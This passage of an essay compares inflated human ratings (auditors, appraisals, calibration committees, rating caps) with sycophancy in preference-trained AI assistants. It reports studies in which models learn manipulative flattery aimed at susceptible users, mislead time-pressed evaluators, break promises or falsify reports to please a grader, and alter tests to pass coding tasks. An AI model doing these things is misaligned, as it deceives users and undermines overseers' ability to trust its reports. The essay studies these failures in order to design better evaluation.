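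The rental site Airbnb tried a different solution, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) describe in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. In a large randomised experiment, Airbnb published one group's reviews as soon as the guest or host submitted them. It hid the other group's reviews until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed, so neither side could retaliate for a bad review or return a kind one. Both behaviours became less common, and ratings fell slightly. People also wrote more reviews, perhaps because they wanted to see what the other side had written. But the researchers found no sign that the more honest reviews helped remove bad listings.

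Private feedback produced a larger difference in an online market for freelance work. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) report that the average public rating there rose by about one star out of five over roughly a decade. The platform also asked employers for a private rating that it didn't show to the freelancer. About 15% of employers gave a clearly bad private rating, but only 4% gave three stars or fewer in public.

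The platform later began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings then started to rise too. Employers were still anonymous, so they were probably more worried about damaging someone's livelihood than about retaliation, which is the purpose effect again.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

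Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years, and describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly placed 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
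2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was higher than what factories usually paid.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Careless measurement or faulty instruments would have scattered the errors, so the clustering is strong evidence that auditors chose the numbers to make factories pass.

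Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

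All 233 factories got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed to the improvement. Central payment alone might have done little, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of back-checks could skip the visit and invent the readings. Back-checks might have been enough without central payment if the penalties were severe. The higher fee may also have helped, since proper measurements cost money. Accuracy pay started a year after the rest, so comparing the two years gives a clue about its effect, but auditors also had more experience with the new system by the second year.

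### From customers to training signals

Preference training selects answers much as customers choose garages. It makes the answers people choose more likely, so a flattering assistant can emerge without anyone wanting one.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a review that calls a weak business plan "strong" to one that calls it "weak". Under the standard formula, the reward model scores "strong" about 0.41 points higher. A model that started out equally likely to give either verdict will then say "strong" 60% of the time if β, the strength of training, is 1, and 84% of the time if β is 4. At β = 4, training has turned a mild preference for good news into a strong tendency to give it, even though 40% of people preferred the honest review.

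Who rates the AI's reviews also matters. A founder who clicks thumbs-up on a review of her own plan is rewarding her evaluator, as a factory does when it pays its auditor. A labeller comparing two reviews of a stranger's plan has no plan of their own under review, though labellers who bring their own questions and opinions also have something at stake.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics that earned good ratings. In some runs only 2% of users were susceptible to these tactics, and the models learned to use them on those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, but the result suggests that a model could pass a test on average users and still flatter the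 few who reward it most.

### How much more often models approve

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that users reward flattery. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so "49% more often" than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as "49 percent more likely" to affirm a user's view.

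The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, though it sounds like a ratio. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. A rate 49% higher than that would be 58%, but the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. The gap was therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder correctly reports the gaps in the chart as 38 to 55 points.

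The 49 seems to be the average of results from three collections of messages. On the advice requests, the models' lead over people was 48 points. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and endorsed the behaviour in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts. The third collection had no human verdicts, so the 49 is only partly a comparison between models and people.

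The advice figures also leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of people's. Counting every reply changes the picture:

| Who replied | Openly approved | Openly disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% |

Mistral 7B and the Qwen model openly approved about as often as people did, but all 11 models rarely criticised, openly disapproving in only 2% to 7% of replies. A developer who measures only praise would miss this. However, the human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and advice columns, and both may be blunter than a friend would be. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

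### How users rated the flattering model

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had given the model a hidden instruction to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

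The results of the third experiment, on scales that run up to 7, were as follows.

| Participants' answers after the chat | Flattering model compared with critical model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (9% higher) |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 (8% higher) |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 (9% higher) |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 (13% higher) |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (25% higher) |
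| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The first two experiments showed the same pattern. A warmer or more neutral tone made no detectable difference to how right participants felt, so a developer can't fix the problem just by making an assistant sound less friendly. Telling participants that a person had written the reply didn't change the effect either.

Participants may not have noticed the flattery. In their written comments, 7% of those who got flattering replies and 8% of those who got critical ones described the AI as objective or unbiased. Stanford University (2026), reporting on the research, takes participants' similar views of the two models' objectivity as a sign that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The written comments are weak evidence for this because so few people mentioned objectivity.

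The third experiment can't show that the flattering model made people's judgement worse, because nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. The first two experiments are better evidence of that effect because readers had agreed that the person was at fault.

The experiments also lacked a balanced model, so a developer can't tell from the results whether users would prefer a flattering assistant to one that gave a fair review. One version always took the user's side and the other always opposed it, yet their quality ratings differed by only 9%. If users cared only about approval, the gap should have been much larger.

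Hall and Hart (2026) partly address this in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and described in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated the user's views, one that challenged them, and a popular model without special instructions. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

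The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that the flattering model in the study by Cheng and colleagues wasn't an artificial extreme. But if Hall and Hart divided participants equally, each group had only about 146 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The challenging chatbot's benefits are also uncertain, because people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they write more when they are defending themselves.

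Willingness to return may be an even less reliable signal over longer periods. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. They found that talking to people became less rewarding by comparison. A developer who saw these users return more often might conclude that the assistant had become more useful.

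### What OpenAI's checks missed

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. Two days later it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and in a longer account a few days later.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift once the main reward signal had weakened. Using these clicks had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong, and each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company also had some evidence that the model's memory of earlier chats could make the problem worse.

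Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, checked for dangerous behaviour, and gave the model to a small group of users. The results looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the only warning came from the expert testers.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If a model has learned to flatter from users' approval, asking more users whether they approve won't reveal the fault. Similarly, a factory's satisfaction with an auditor it chose is not evidence that the audit was sound. OpenAI said afterwards that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics were good.

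### Ratings from people with no stake

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool is to train an assistant on ratings from people who have no stake in how the work is judged. Experts can rescore a random sample of the assistant's verdicts in place of back-checks, and a reward for agreeing with trusted scores takes the place of accuracy pay. Random assignment has no practical counterpart, because users choose their own assistants. A company that trains on disinterested ratings may still lose customers to a more flattering rival. It may also undo the benefit of those ratings by choosing between versions of the assistant by how often users return.

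Evaluators can be wrong even when they have no stake in the result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers to common misconceptions. Some chose a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception over a correct one. The misconceptions weren't their own, so the raters had no obvious reason to defend them and could have been fooled by the persuasive answer.

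Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people with limited time judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Preference training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Even evaluators who don't depend on those they evaluate need adequate tools and enough time to check the work.

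The instructions to labellers matter too. If a developer asks which review of a business plan is "better", a considerate labeller may pick the one the founder would enjoy more. It would be safer to ask which review describes the plan's faults more accurately, and not to tell labellers who wrote the plan or what the writer hopes to hear.

### Expert labels

Experts can notice faults that other raters miss. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive models' answers were and compared the factual errors reported by ordinary annotators with those reported by experts. Ordinary annotators were more likely to overlook errors in assertive text. The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o are consistent with this finding.

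These results make expert labels promising, but they don't show what happens when a developer trains an assistant on experts' ratings of drafts and plans instead of users' ratings. Testing this would require two versions of the same model that differed only in who supplied the ratings, and a test on work that neither the experts nor the users had seen.

Experts are expensive, so a developer could train mainly on cheaper disinterested ratings and have experts rate a random sample of replies, as the regulator did with its engineers. Experts can also become dependent on the developer. A consultant who wants another contract has a reason to say that the new model is excellent, so it makes sense to collect consultants' scores without revealing which version produced each reply.

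### Rewards after the outcome

A third approach is to wait to evaluate advice until people know how it turned out. Carrell and West did this by looking at students' grades in the next course, which showed something about their professors that ratings at the end of the first course did not show.

Waiting to see how a reply turns out is slow, so *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome. For example, a shopper might ask an assistant whether a television has a certain feature. In ordinary preference training, someone rates the reply immediately, and a confident "yes" does well even if it is false. In RLHS, the rater first sees a plausible outcome, such as the shopper buying the television and finding that the feature is missing, and then rates the reply.

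They tested the method in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Models trained on immediate ratings could satisfy users while leaving them worse off. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome substantially reduced this problem, and an evaluation with human participants also favoured the method. Of the three alternatives to users' immediate approval, this one has the best direct evidence that it improves a trained model.

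Business plans are harder to judge than whether a television has a feature, because a café's success depends on many things, including luck. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue from theory that the method can help even when the model itself simulates the outcome. But an overoptimistic model may simulate a thriving café from a weak plan, which would inflate the reward. A developer could reduce this risk by basing the simulations on records of what happened to similar businesses, or by using the method only for faults with predictable consequences, such as a forecast that leaves out rent.

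A developer who learns only from real outcomes will also have little evidence about when discouraging advice was right, because people who follow that advice drop their plans. If an assistant talks a founder out of opening a café, nobody finds out whether the café would have failed.

### What users' approval can still measure

One could object that a developer who ignores satisfied users loses valuable information. Only users know whether a reply answered the question they meant to ask, whether they understood it and whether the suggested change worked. eBay's sellers apparently improved because buyers could complain freely, and students' ratings at the Air Force Academy reflected achievement in the current course. The modest gap in quality ratings between the flattering and critical models also suggests that users respond to more than approval.

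The objection holds for these matters, but it doesn't justify using approval to decide the verdict. A founder can judge whether a review of her plan was clear. But she asked for the review because she couldn't be sure how good the plan was, so she is badly placed to judge whether a score of 3 out of 10 was too low.

A developer can keep the useful part of user feedback by comparing only replies that convey the same verdict. Suppose two replies both give the café plan a 3 and point out the missing rent and wages. Since neither brings better news, users who prefer one may be responding to a clearer or kinder explanation, and training can safely reward either quality. This requires the frozen score and list of faults from blind scoring, and a check that the preferred reply hasn't made the faults sound less serious.

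The question users are asked also matters. In a survey cited in *Designed to Agree*, people said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI, but participants in Hall and Hart's experiment preferred the chatbot that validated them. Asking "Did this review find a problem you had missed?" would probably reward different replies than a thumbs-up button does. Asking the founder again a month later, after she has spoken to a landlord and an accountant, would bring her answer closer to a measure of the outcome.

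## Review by superiors and calibration committees

In many companies, a superior reviews a manager's ratings before employees see them. Having to justify the ratings might offset the pressure on the manager to please employees. The equivalent for an AI assistant is a person or a second model that reviews its feedback on users' work. The effect of such review seems to depend on whether the rater knows what the reviewer wants to hear.

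### Known and unknown opinions

Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, describes an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people gave their thoughts on three controversial social issues. Some expected to stay anonymous, and others expected to justify their views face to face to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Only those facing a listener with unknown views thought about the issues in a more complex way. Those facing a liberal or a conservative moved towards the view they expected the listener to hold. Tetlock attributes this to people avoiding mental effort when they can. They can easily agree with a reviewer whose opinion they know, but otherwise they have to think of possible objections and prepare for them.

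Timing mattered too. In another experiment, people read the evidence from a murder case, with either the signs of guilt or the signs of innocence first. The order swayed their verdicts unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify them. People who learned this only afterwards were still swayed. So the prospect of review seems to help by making people read more carefully, and it comes too late once they have finished.

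Mero and Motowidlo (1995) applied these ideas to appraisal in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*. They had 247 undergraduates watch videotaped scenes of four subordinates at work and rate each subordinate. The researchers set each subordinate's level of performance by varying the mix of good and bad scenes. Some students had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing, while the others rated anonymously. The researchers also gave different students different information about earlier ratings.

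| What students heard about earlier ratings | What this implied they should do | Effect of having to justify ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No particular direction | More accurate ratings |
| They were too low | Rate everyone higher | Higher ratings |
| They were too high to show differences | Rate as accurately as possible | Ratings closer to what was asked |
| Women had received lower ratings than men | Rate the women higher | No clear effect |

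The students who had to justify their ratings paid more attention and took better notes. Despite this care, those who were told that earlier ratings were too low inflated theirs more than the anonymous raters did. The effect didn't appear in ratings of women, which may be because it is hard to justify raising ratings for women only.

Results from other studies are more mixed. Fredholm describes an experiment by Corrigan (1994) in which raters became less accurate when they had to answer to a supervisor who thought the subordinate's work was poor. Raters who didn't know the supervisor's opinion were no more accurate than raters who answered to nobody. The pressure may have been too weak, because the "supervisor" was an instructor with 1,200 students. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), students expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors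 and seemed to focus on the possibility of having to give a low rating. Smith (2012), in *The effects of accountability on leniency reduction in self- and peer ratings*, found only partial support for the idea that answering to a supervisor or professor reduces leniency.

Fredholm's own experiment comes closest to a manager's real position, because all her raters expected to face the ratee. Female students watched a 15-minute lecture by a teaching assistant and expected to discuss their ratings with the assistant afterwards. Some also expected a faculty member to review the ratings, and others expected to explain them to the faculty member in person. The more the raters had to answer to the faculty member, the closer the overall level of their ratings came to that of expert raters. This suggests that a reviewer can partly offset the pressure of facing the ratee.

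*The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings* (Harari and Rudolph, 2017) is a meta-analysis of this research. Answering to the ratee tends to raise ratings, while answering to a superior can make them more accurate, so a single average for all accountable raters would be hard to use. Tenbrink and Speer (2023), in *Accountability during Performance Appraisals*, note that earlier research had identified the audience as an important influence, and they developed a questionnaire that measures the pressure managers feel from different audiences.

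These findings apply most directly to the people who label training data or supply expert scores, since they are human raters too. Before they start, a developer could tell them that they will have to explain some of their scores in writing. The developer could also avoid hinting at which scores would be welcome. Remarks like "Our assistant has been too harsh lately" led Mero and Motowidlo's accountable raters to inflate their ratings.

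### What a calibration committee does

A calibration committee is a group of managers who review the ratings that supervisors propose and change those they consider wrong. According to Emory Business (2018), it usually consists of second-level managers who meet with the supervisors before employees receive their ratings. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, describe the procedure at a large professional services firm:

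1. The supervisor collects ratings from the leaders of the projects an employee worked on, meets the employee, and forms an initial rating from 1 to 5.
2. The supervisors and partners of an office meet, and each supervisor presents their subordinates and defends the initial ratings.
3. The committee compares these ratings with project ratings, overtime and hours billed to clients. Members who have worked with the employee describe their own experience.
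4. The committee agrees on a final rating that reflects how the employee compares with peers. This rating affects raises and bonuses. The committee then decides whom to promote.
5. The supervisors leave the room, and the remaining members rate them, partly on how they rated their subordinates.

At another company, described in Strategic Finance, the committees first agreed on what performance each rating level required. They then reviewed everyone who shared a bonus pool, so that a 4 from one supervisor would mean the same as a 4 from another.

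### How committees change ratings

*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) analysed ratings from a large multinational company. The committees changed only 25% of the ratings, but they lowered ratings much more often than they raised them, and by larger amounts. They tended to lower ratings from supervisors who rated higher than average and raise ratings from those who rated lower. The final ratings were more consistent across supervisors and less lenient, but also more compressed.

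Compressing supervisors' ratings towards the average can remove real differences along with any inflation, because a supervisor may give high ratings to a team that is excellent. The committees evidently did more than compress the ratings, since they lowered them overall, but nobody had an independent measure of how large the adjustments should have been.

The same researchers report in *Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews* that supervisors gave lower ratings in the year after the committee lowered theirs, but not by the full amount of the correction. The committee therefore had to keep correcting. A reviewer that corrects an AI assistant's replies before users see them would have to do the same, because the assistant doesn't change unless the developer trains it on the corrections.

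Grabner and colleagues studied a firm that went further by making supervisors' own ratings and careers depend on how they rated others. The data cover 952 supervisors from 2010 to 2012, with each supervisor counted once per year. In 23% of these cases, the committee lowered at least one of the supervisor's ratings and raised none. The reverse happened in only 4%. Supervisors had a reason to inflate ratings, since those with highly rated subordinates received higher ratings themselves.

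The committee's treatment of supervisors discouraged this inflation. A supervisor whose ratings it had lowered by more than the average was 13% more likely to receive a 3 or less. Supervisors who formally submitted initial ratings only for their best people were 37% more likely to receive such a rating, apparently because the committee suspected them of hiding the weaker ones. Supervisors who distinguished clearly between good and poor work were also more likely to be promoted. Those in the top quarter for spread of ratings had a 28% higher chance of promotion than those in the bottom quarter.

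These results show what the committee punished and rewarded, but not whether this made supervisors more honest. "Inflated" here means that the committee disagreed with the rating, so a committee as lenient as its supervisors would have left overly high ratings unchanged and punished nobody.

Developers would also need to adapt the reward for a wide spread of ratings. Grabner and colleagues argue that supervisors can't easily fake a wide spread, because giving low ratings has unpleasant consequences for them. A model faces no such consequences, so it could learn to earn this reward by giving low scores at random. Its reward should depend on whether the low scores go to work that experts also consider weak. Just as weak employees can be hidden from review, an assistant can hide a business plan's missing costs if the reviewer sees only the assistant's summary, so the reviewer should read the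 plan itself.

### Rating higher because a committee will review

*Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* (Patterson, 2023) reports an online experiment at the University of Waterloo that varied whether supervisors expected a committee of their peers to review their ratings, and whether they received guidance on how ratings should be distributed. The results suggest that expecting a committee made supervisors more lenient, especially toward low performers. The guidance reduced leniency and weakened the effect of expecting a committee.

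Bargaining could explain this, since a supervisor who expects the committee to lower some ratings may start high to leave room. The committee's make-up may also matter, because Patterson's supervisors expected review by peers, who might be easier to face than superiors. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, also describe a conflict of incentives inherent in calibration.

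Patterson's result is consistent with the company data, because the supervisors in those companies already knew a committee would review their ratings. Suppose an employee deserves a 2. Without a committee, the supervisor would give a 3. With one, the supervisor proposes a 4 and the committee lowers it to a 3. The company's records show a one-point correction, but the employee gets the same inflated rating as without a committee. If the committee changes only a quarter of ratings, many of the 4s will remain, and the average could be higher than without a committee.

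A developer who adds a reviewer could make the same mistake by counting how often it corrects the assistant. If training rewards the assistant when users like the final reply, and the reviewer regularly tones down praise, the assistant may learn to start with more praise. A safer test is to train and run one system with the reviewer and another without it, then compare both systems' final replies with expert scores for the same drafts.

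### Panels of LLM judges

Developers sometimes use several LLM judges as a panel and average their scores. This reduces random error but leaves any bias the judges share. If every judge overrates feedback by *b* points on average, and its remaining errors have a standard deviation of σ, then the typical error of a panel of *n* judges is

√( b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' remaining errors. It is 0 if those errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same ones. The number of judges appears only in the last term, so adding judges can't reduce b. The following figures assume b = 1.5 and σ = 1 on a ten-point scale.

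| Judges on the panel | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.66 |

Going from one judge to a hundred barely helps. If the developer instead estimates the shared bias with an anchor set and subtracts it, the typical error of five judges falls to 0.45 when ρ is 0 and to 0.77 when ρ is 0.5.

Real judges share biases. All 11 of Sunkavalli's English essay judges were harsh, so any panel drawn from them would have been harsh too. In the study by Abdoli and colleagues, four judges were too generous and GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict. Averaging all five would have left the scores at least 2.3 percentage points too high, a larger bias than GPT-5.4 had alone. A panel helps more when its judges have opposite biases, but then the result depends on which judges the developer picks.

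Voting can make shared leniency worse. Suppose 14 judges each reject 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, rates similar to those of many of the models that Jain and colleagues tested on student programs. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would perform as follows.

| Rule for rejecting feedback | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 25% | 4% |
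| At least 8 of 14 judges object | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| At least 4 of 14 judges object | 48% | 0.2% |

A majority vote helps only if each judge is right more often than wrong, and these judges are usually wrong about invalid feedback. The actual majority vote caught more of it than one would expect from the table, because the judges' errors overlapped, but it still missed most of it. A rule that lets a minority reject feedback works better with lenient judges, but it would make a harsh panel even harsher. The developer has to know whether the judges are lenient or harsh before choosing the rule.

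Members of a calibration committee may have worked with the employee on projects the supervisor never saw, whereas LLM judges usually all read the same text. A second judge would probably contribute more if it had new information, such as the accounts behind a business plan or a few plans that experts have already scored.

### When the reviewer's scores train the model

If the developer trains the assistant on a reviewer's scores, the reviewer has more influence, but the assistant also learns from each score what the reviewer likes. Even if it didn't know the reviewer's opinion at first, it may end up like a rater who knows what the boss wants to hear.

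*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

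The researchers gave the models false beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred code in style A and users preferred style B, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy wrote more code in style A than the second did, the model was favouring the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

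Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as when users and leadership disagreed. So the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to any preference they read about. But the trend was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

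The researchers then tested the model's honesty when it conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
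|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more dishonest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted results, but it was also more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. The students in Mero and Motowidlo's study responded similarly, giving more accurate or more inflated ratings depending on what they had heard.

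A grader that rewards cheating may make a model more responsive to the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On one measure of coding style, the grader's preferences shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in a similar version.

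These results show that training can make a model follow its grader's wishes more than those of the people it is supposed to serve. They don't show how much an assistant would flatter users to please a reviewer, because none of the models reviewed a user's work, and the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks.

### Checking the reviewer's own standard

People who must justify their feedback to a superior shift it towards whatever that reviewer rewards. Similarly, if a reviewer gives encouraging replies higher scores, training an AI assistant on those scores can teach it to flatter users, even if no user ever rates a reply. A developer therefore has to check what the reviewer rewards before relying on it.

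One way to test a reviewer is to take plans that experts have scored and write three replies to each, one too kind, one accurate and one too harsh. For a café plan that deserves a 3 out of 10, the replies might convey a 7, a 3 and a 1. The reviewer should give the accurate reply the highest score. The set should include strong plans as well, because a reviewer that always prefers replies conveying a score near 3 could pass a test of only weak plans. The replies should be about equally long and well written, so that the reviewer can't identify the accurate one by its style.

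The reviewer's instructions should treat both flattery and harshness as errors, as accuracy pay does. The instruction "Reward replies whose verdict matches the quality of the plan" is therefore safer than "Penalise flattery".

Passing this test once isn't enough, because training may expose weaknesses in the reviewer that the three replies didn't. Experts whose ratings weren't used in training should also score some of the finished assistant's feedback, because OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with users showed that the kind of judgement used in training makes a poor final check. Some of these checks should use ordinary conversations with no sign of a test or grader, since a model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test.

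## Caps on high ratings and forced comparisons

A calibration committee can lower an inflated rating, but its members can also agree to leave it unchanged. Some organisations therefore limit the ratings that managers can give. For example, a company might let a manager with ten employees give the top rating to no more than two of them. There are four main limits of this kind.

| Device | What the rater has to do | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
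|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | Give each rating to a set share of employees | A high average | Favourites get the good ratings |
| Cap on the top rating | Keep top ratings below a set share | Too many top ratings | Too many second-best ratings |
| Ranking | Put employees in order from best to worst | Raising everyone at once | Nobody learns whether the best is good |
| Forced choice | Pick between equally flattering statements | Picking whatever sounds kindest | Raters guess which statement counts |

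The term "forced distribution" covers the first two. Both discourage generosity, because a manager who gives one employee a top rating has one fewer to give to the others. But a cap is much weaker than a fixed distribution. If a company uses a five-point scale and lets 40% of employees receive a 4 or a 5, a lenient manager can still reach an average of 3.8 by giving 40% of the team a 5 and everyone else a 3, including the employee who deserves a 1.

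Forced choice, which US Army psychologists developed in the 1940s, works by hiding the scoring from the rater. The designer collects statements about employees and measures how favourable each one sounds and how well it separates good employees from mediocre ones. The designer then pairs statements that sound equally favourable but differ in how well they separate employees. A manager might have to choose between "is always courteous to visitors" and "finishes reports without reminders". Only the second adds to the score, but a manager who wants to be kind can't tell that. One drawback is that managers can't explain their ratings when giving feedback, because they don't know what ratings they gave.

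### An experiment with forced ratings

Forced distributions are common, but Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of only one experiment that had compared them with ratings that supervisors choose freely. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) describe it in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*. Participants did a real task in small groups, and a supervisor gave each worker a rating that determined the worker's bonus. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to give different ratings to different workers.

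Workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to differentiate between them. An earlier version of the paper, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2010), put the gain at about 8% and also found that workers did better under supervisors who differentiated by choice. This suggests that the benefit came from linking the bonus to the work, and that the rule helped by making reluctant supervisors link the two.

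The gain was less clear among participants who had already worked under free ratings. They may have compared the forced ratings with the generous ones they were used to. Most employers that introduce a forced distribution have staff who are used to free ratings, so the larger figures may overstate the gain these employers would see.

The forced distribution did harm when workers could easily sabotage one another. Unlike under free ratings, a colleague's good work can lower a worker's bonus, so damaging that work becomes worthwhile.

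The experiment measured how much people produced, not whether their ratings were right. A forced distribution can motivate workers and still give many of them the wrong rating, especially in small groups.

### Ten teams of five

Suppose a company has ten teams of five people and lets each manager give the top rating to 20% of the team, which is one person. Ten of the 50 employees are excellent, so the cap is right for the company as a whole. But three teams have two excellent members. Those three managers must each rate an excellent person too low, even if they judge everyone perfectly.

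The other four excellent employees are spread over seven teams, so at least three teams have none. If the company treats the 20% as a quota to fill, the managers of those teams must give a top rating to someone who doesn't deserve it. At least six people then get the wrong rating, even though no manager has misjudged anyone or tried to be kind.

Even if each employee independently has a 20% chance of being excellent, a 20% cap will exclude some excellent people on average, and we can calculate how many.

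| People under one cap | Top ratings allowed | Share of excellent people left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 17% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% |
| 500 | 100 | 4% |

A cap on high ratings is accurate only if every group has the same share of excellent people, and small groups vary too much for that. Chance differences tend to even out in larger groups. But if talent is uneven for a reason, such as one department hiring better people than another, the cap will be wrong however large the groups are.

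### The US Army's limit on top ratings

The Army has capped the top rating in its officer evaluations since 1997, after ratings on earlier forms had become inflated. Under Army Regulation 623-3, an officer's "senior rater", who is usually two levels up, compares the officer with others of the same rank and can rate fewer than half of them "most qualified". If a "most qualified" rating would break that limit, the Army's personnel system records it as "highly qualified".

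The Army counts a senior rater's evaluations of each rank cumulatively, across years and assignments. Someone who rates only four captains a year will have rated 20 after five years, and can give the top rating to nine of them. This partly solves the small-group problem, since giving fewer top ratings in a year with one excellent captain leaves more for a year with three. But a senior rater who has used up the top ratings may have to give an excellent officer a lower one because of earlier generosity to someone else.

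A unit could also enlarge the group by having a more senior officer rate more people. The regulation calls this "pooling" and discourages it when the senior officer wouldn't know the people well enough to judge them. A cap is fairer in a large group, but the rater may have seen little of each person's work.

### What happened at Wellesley

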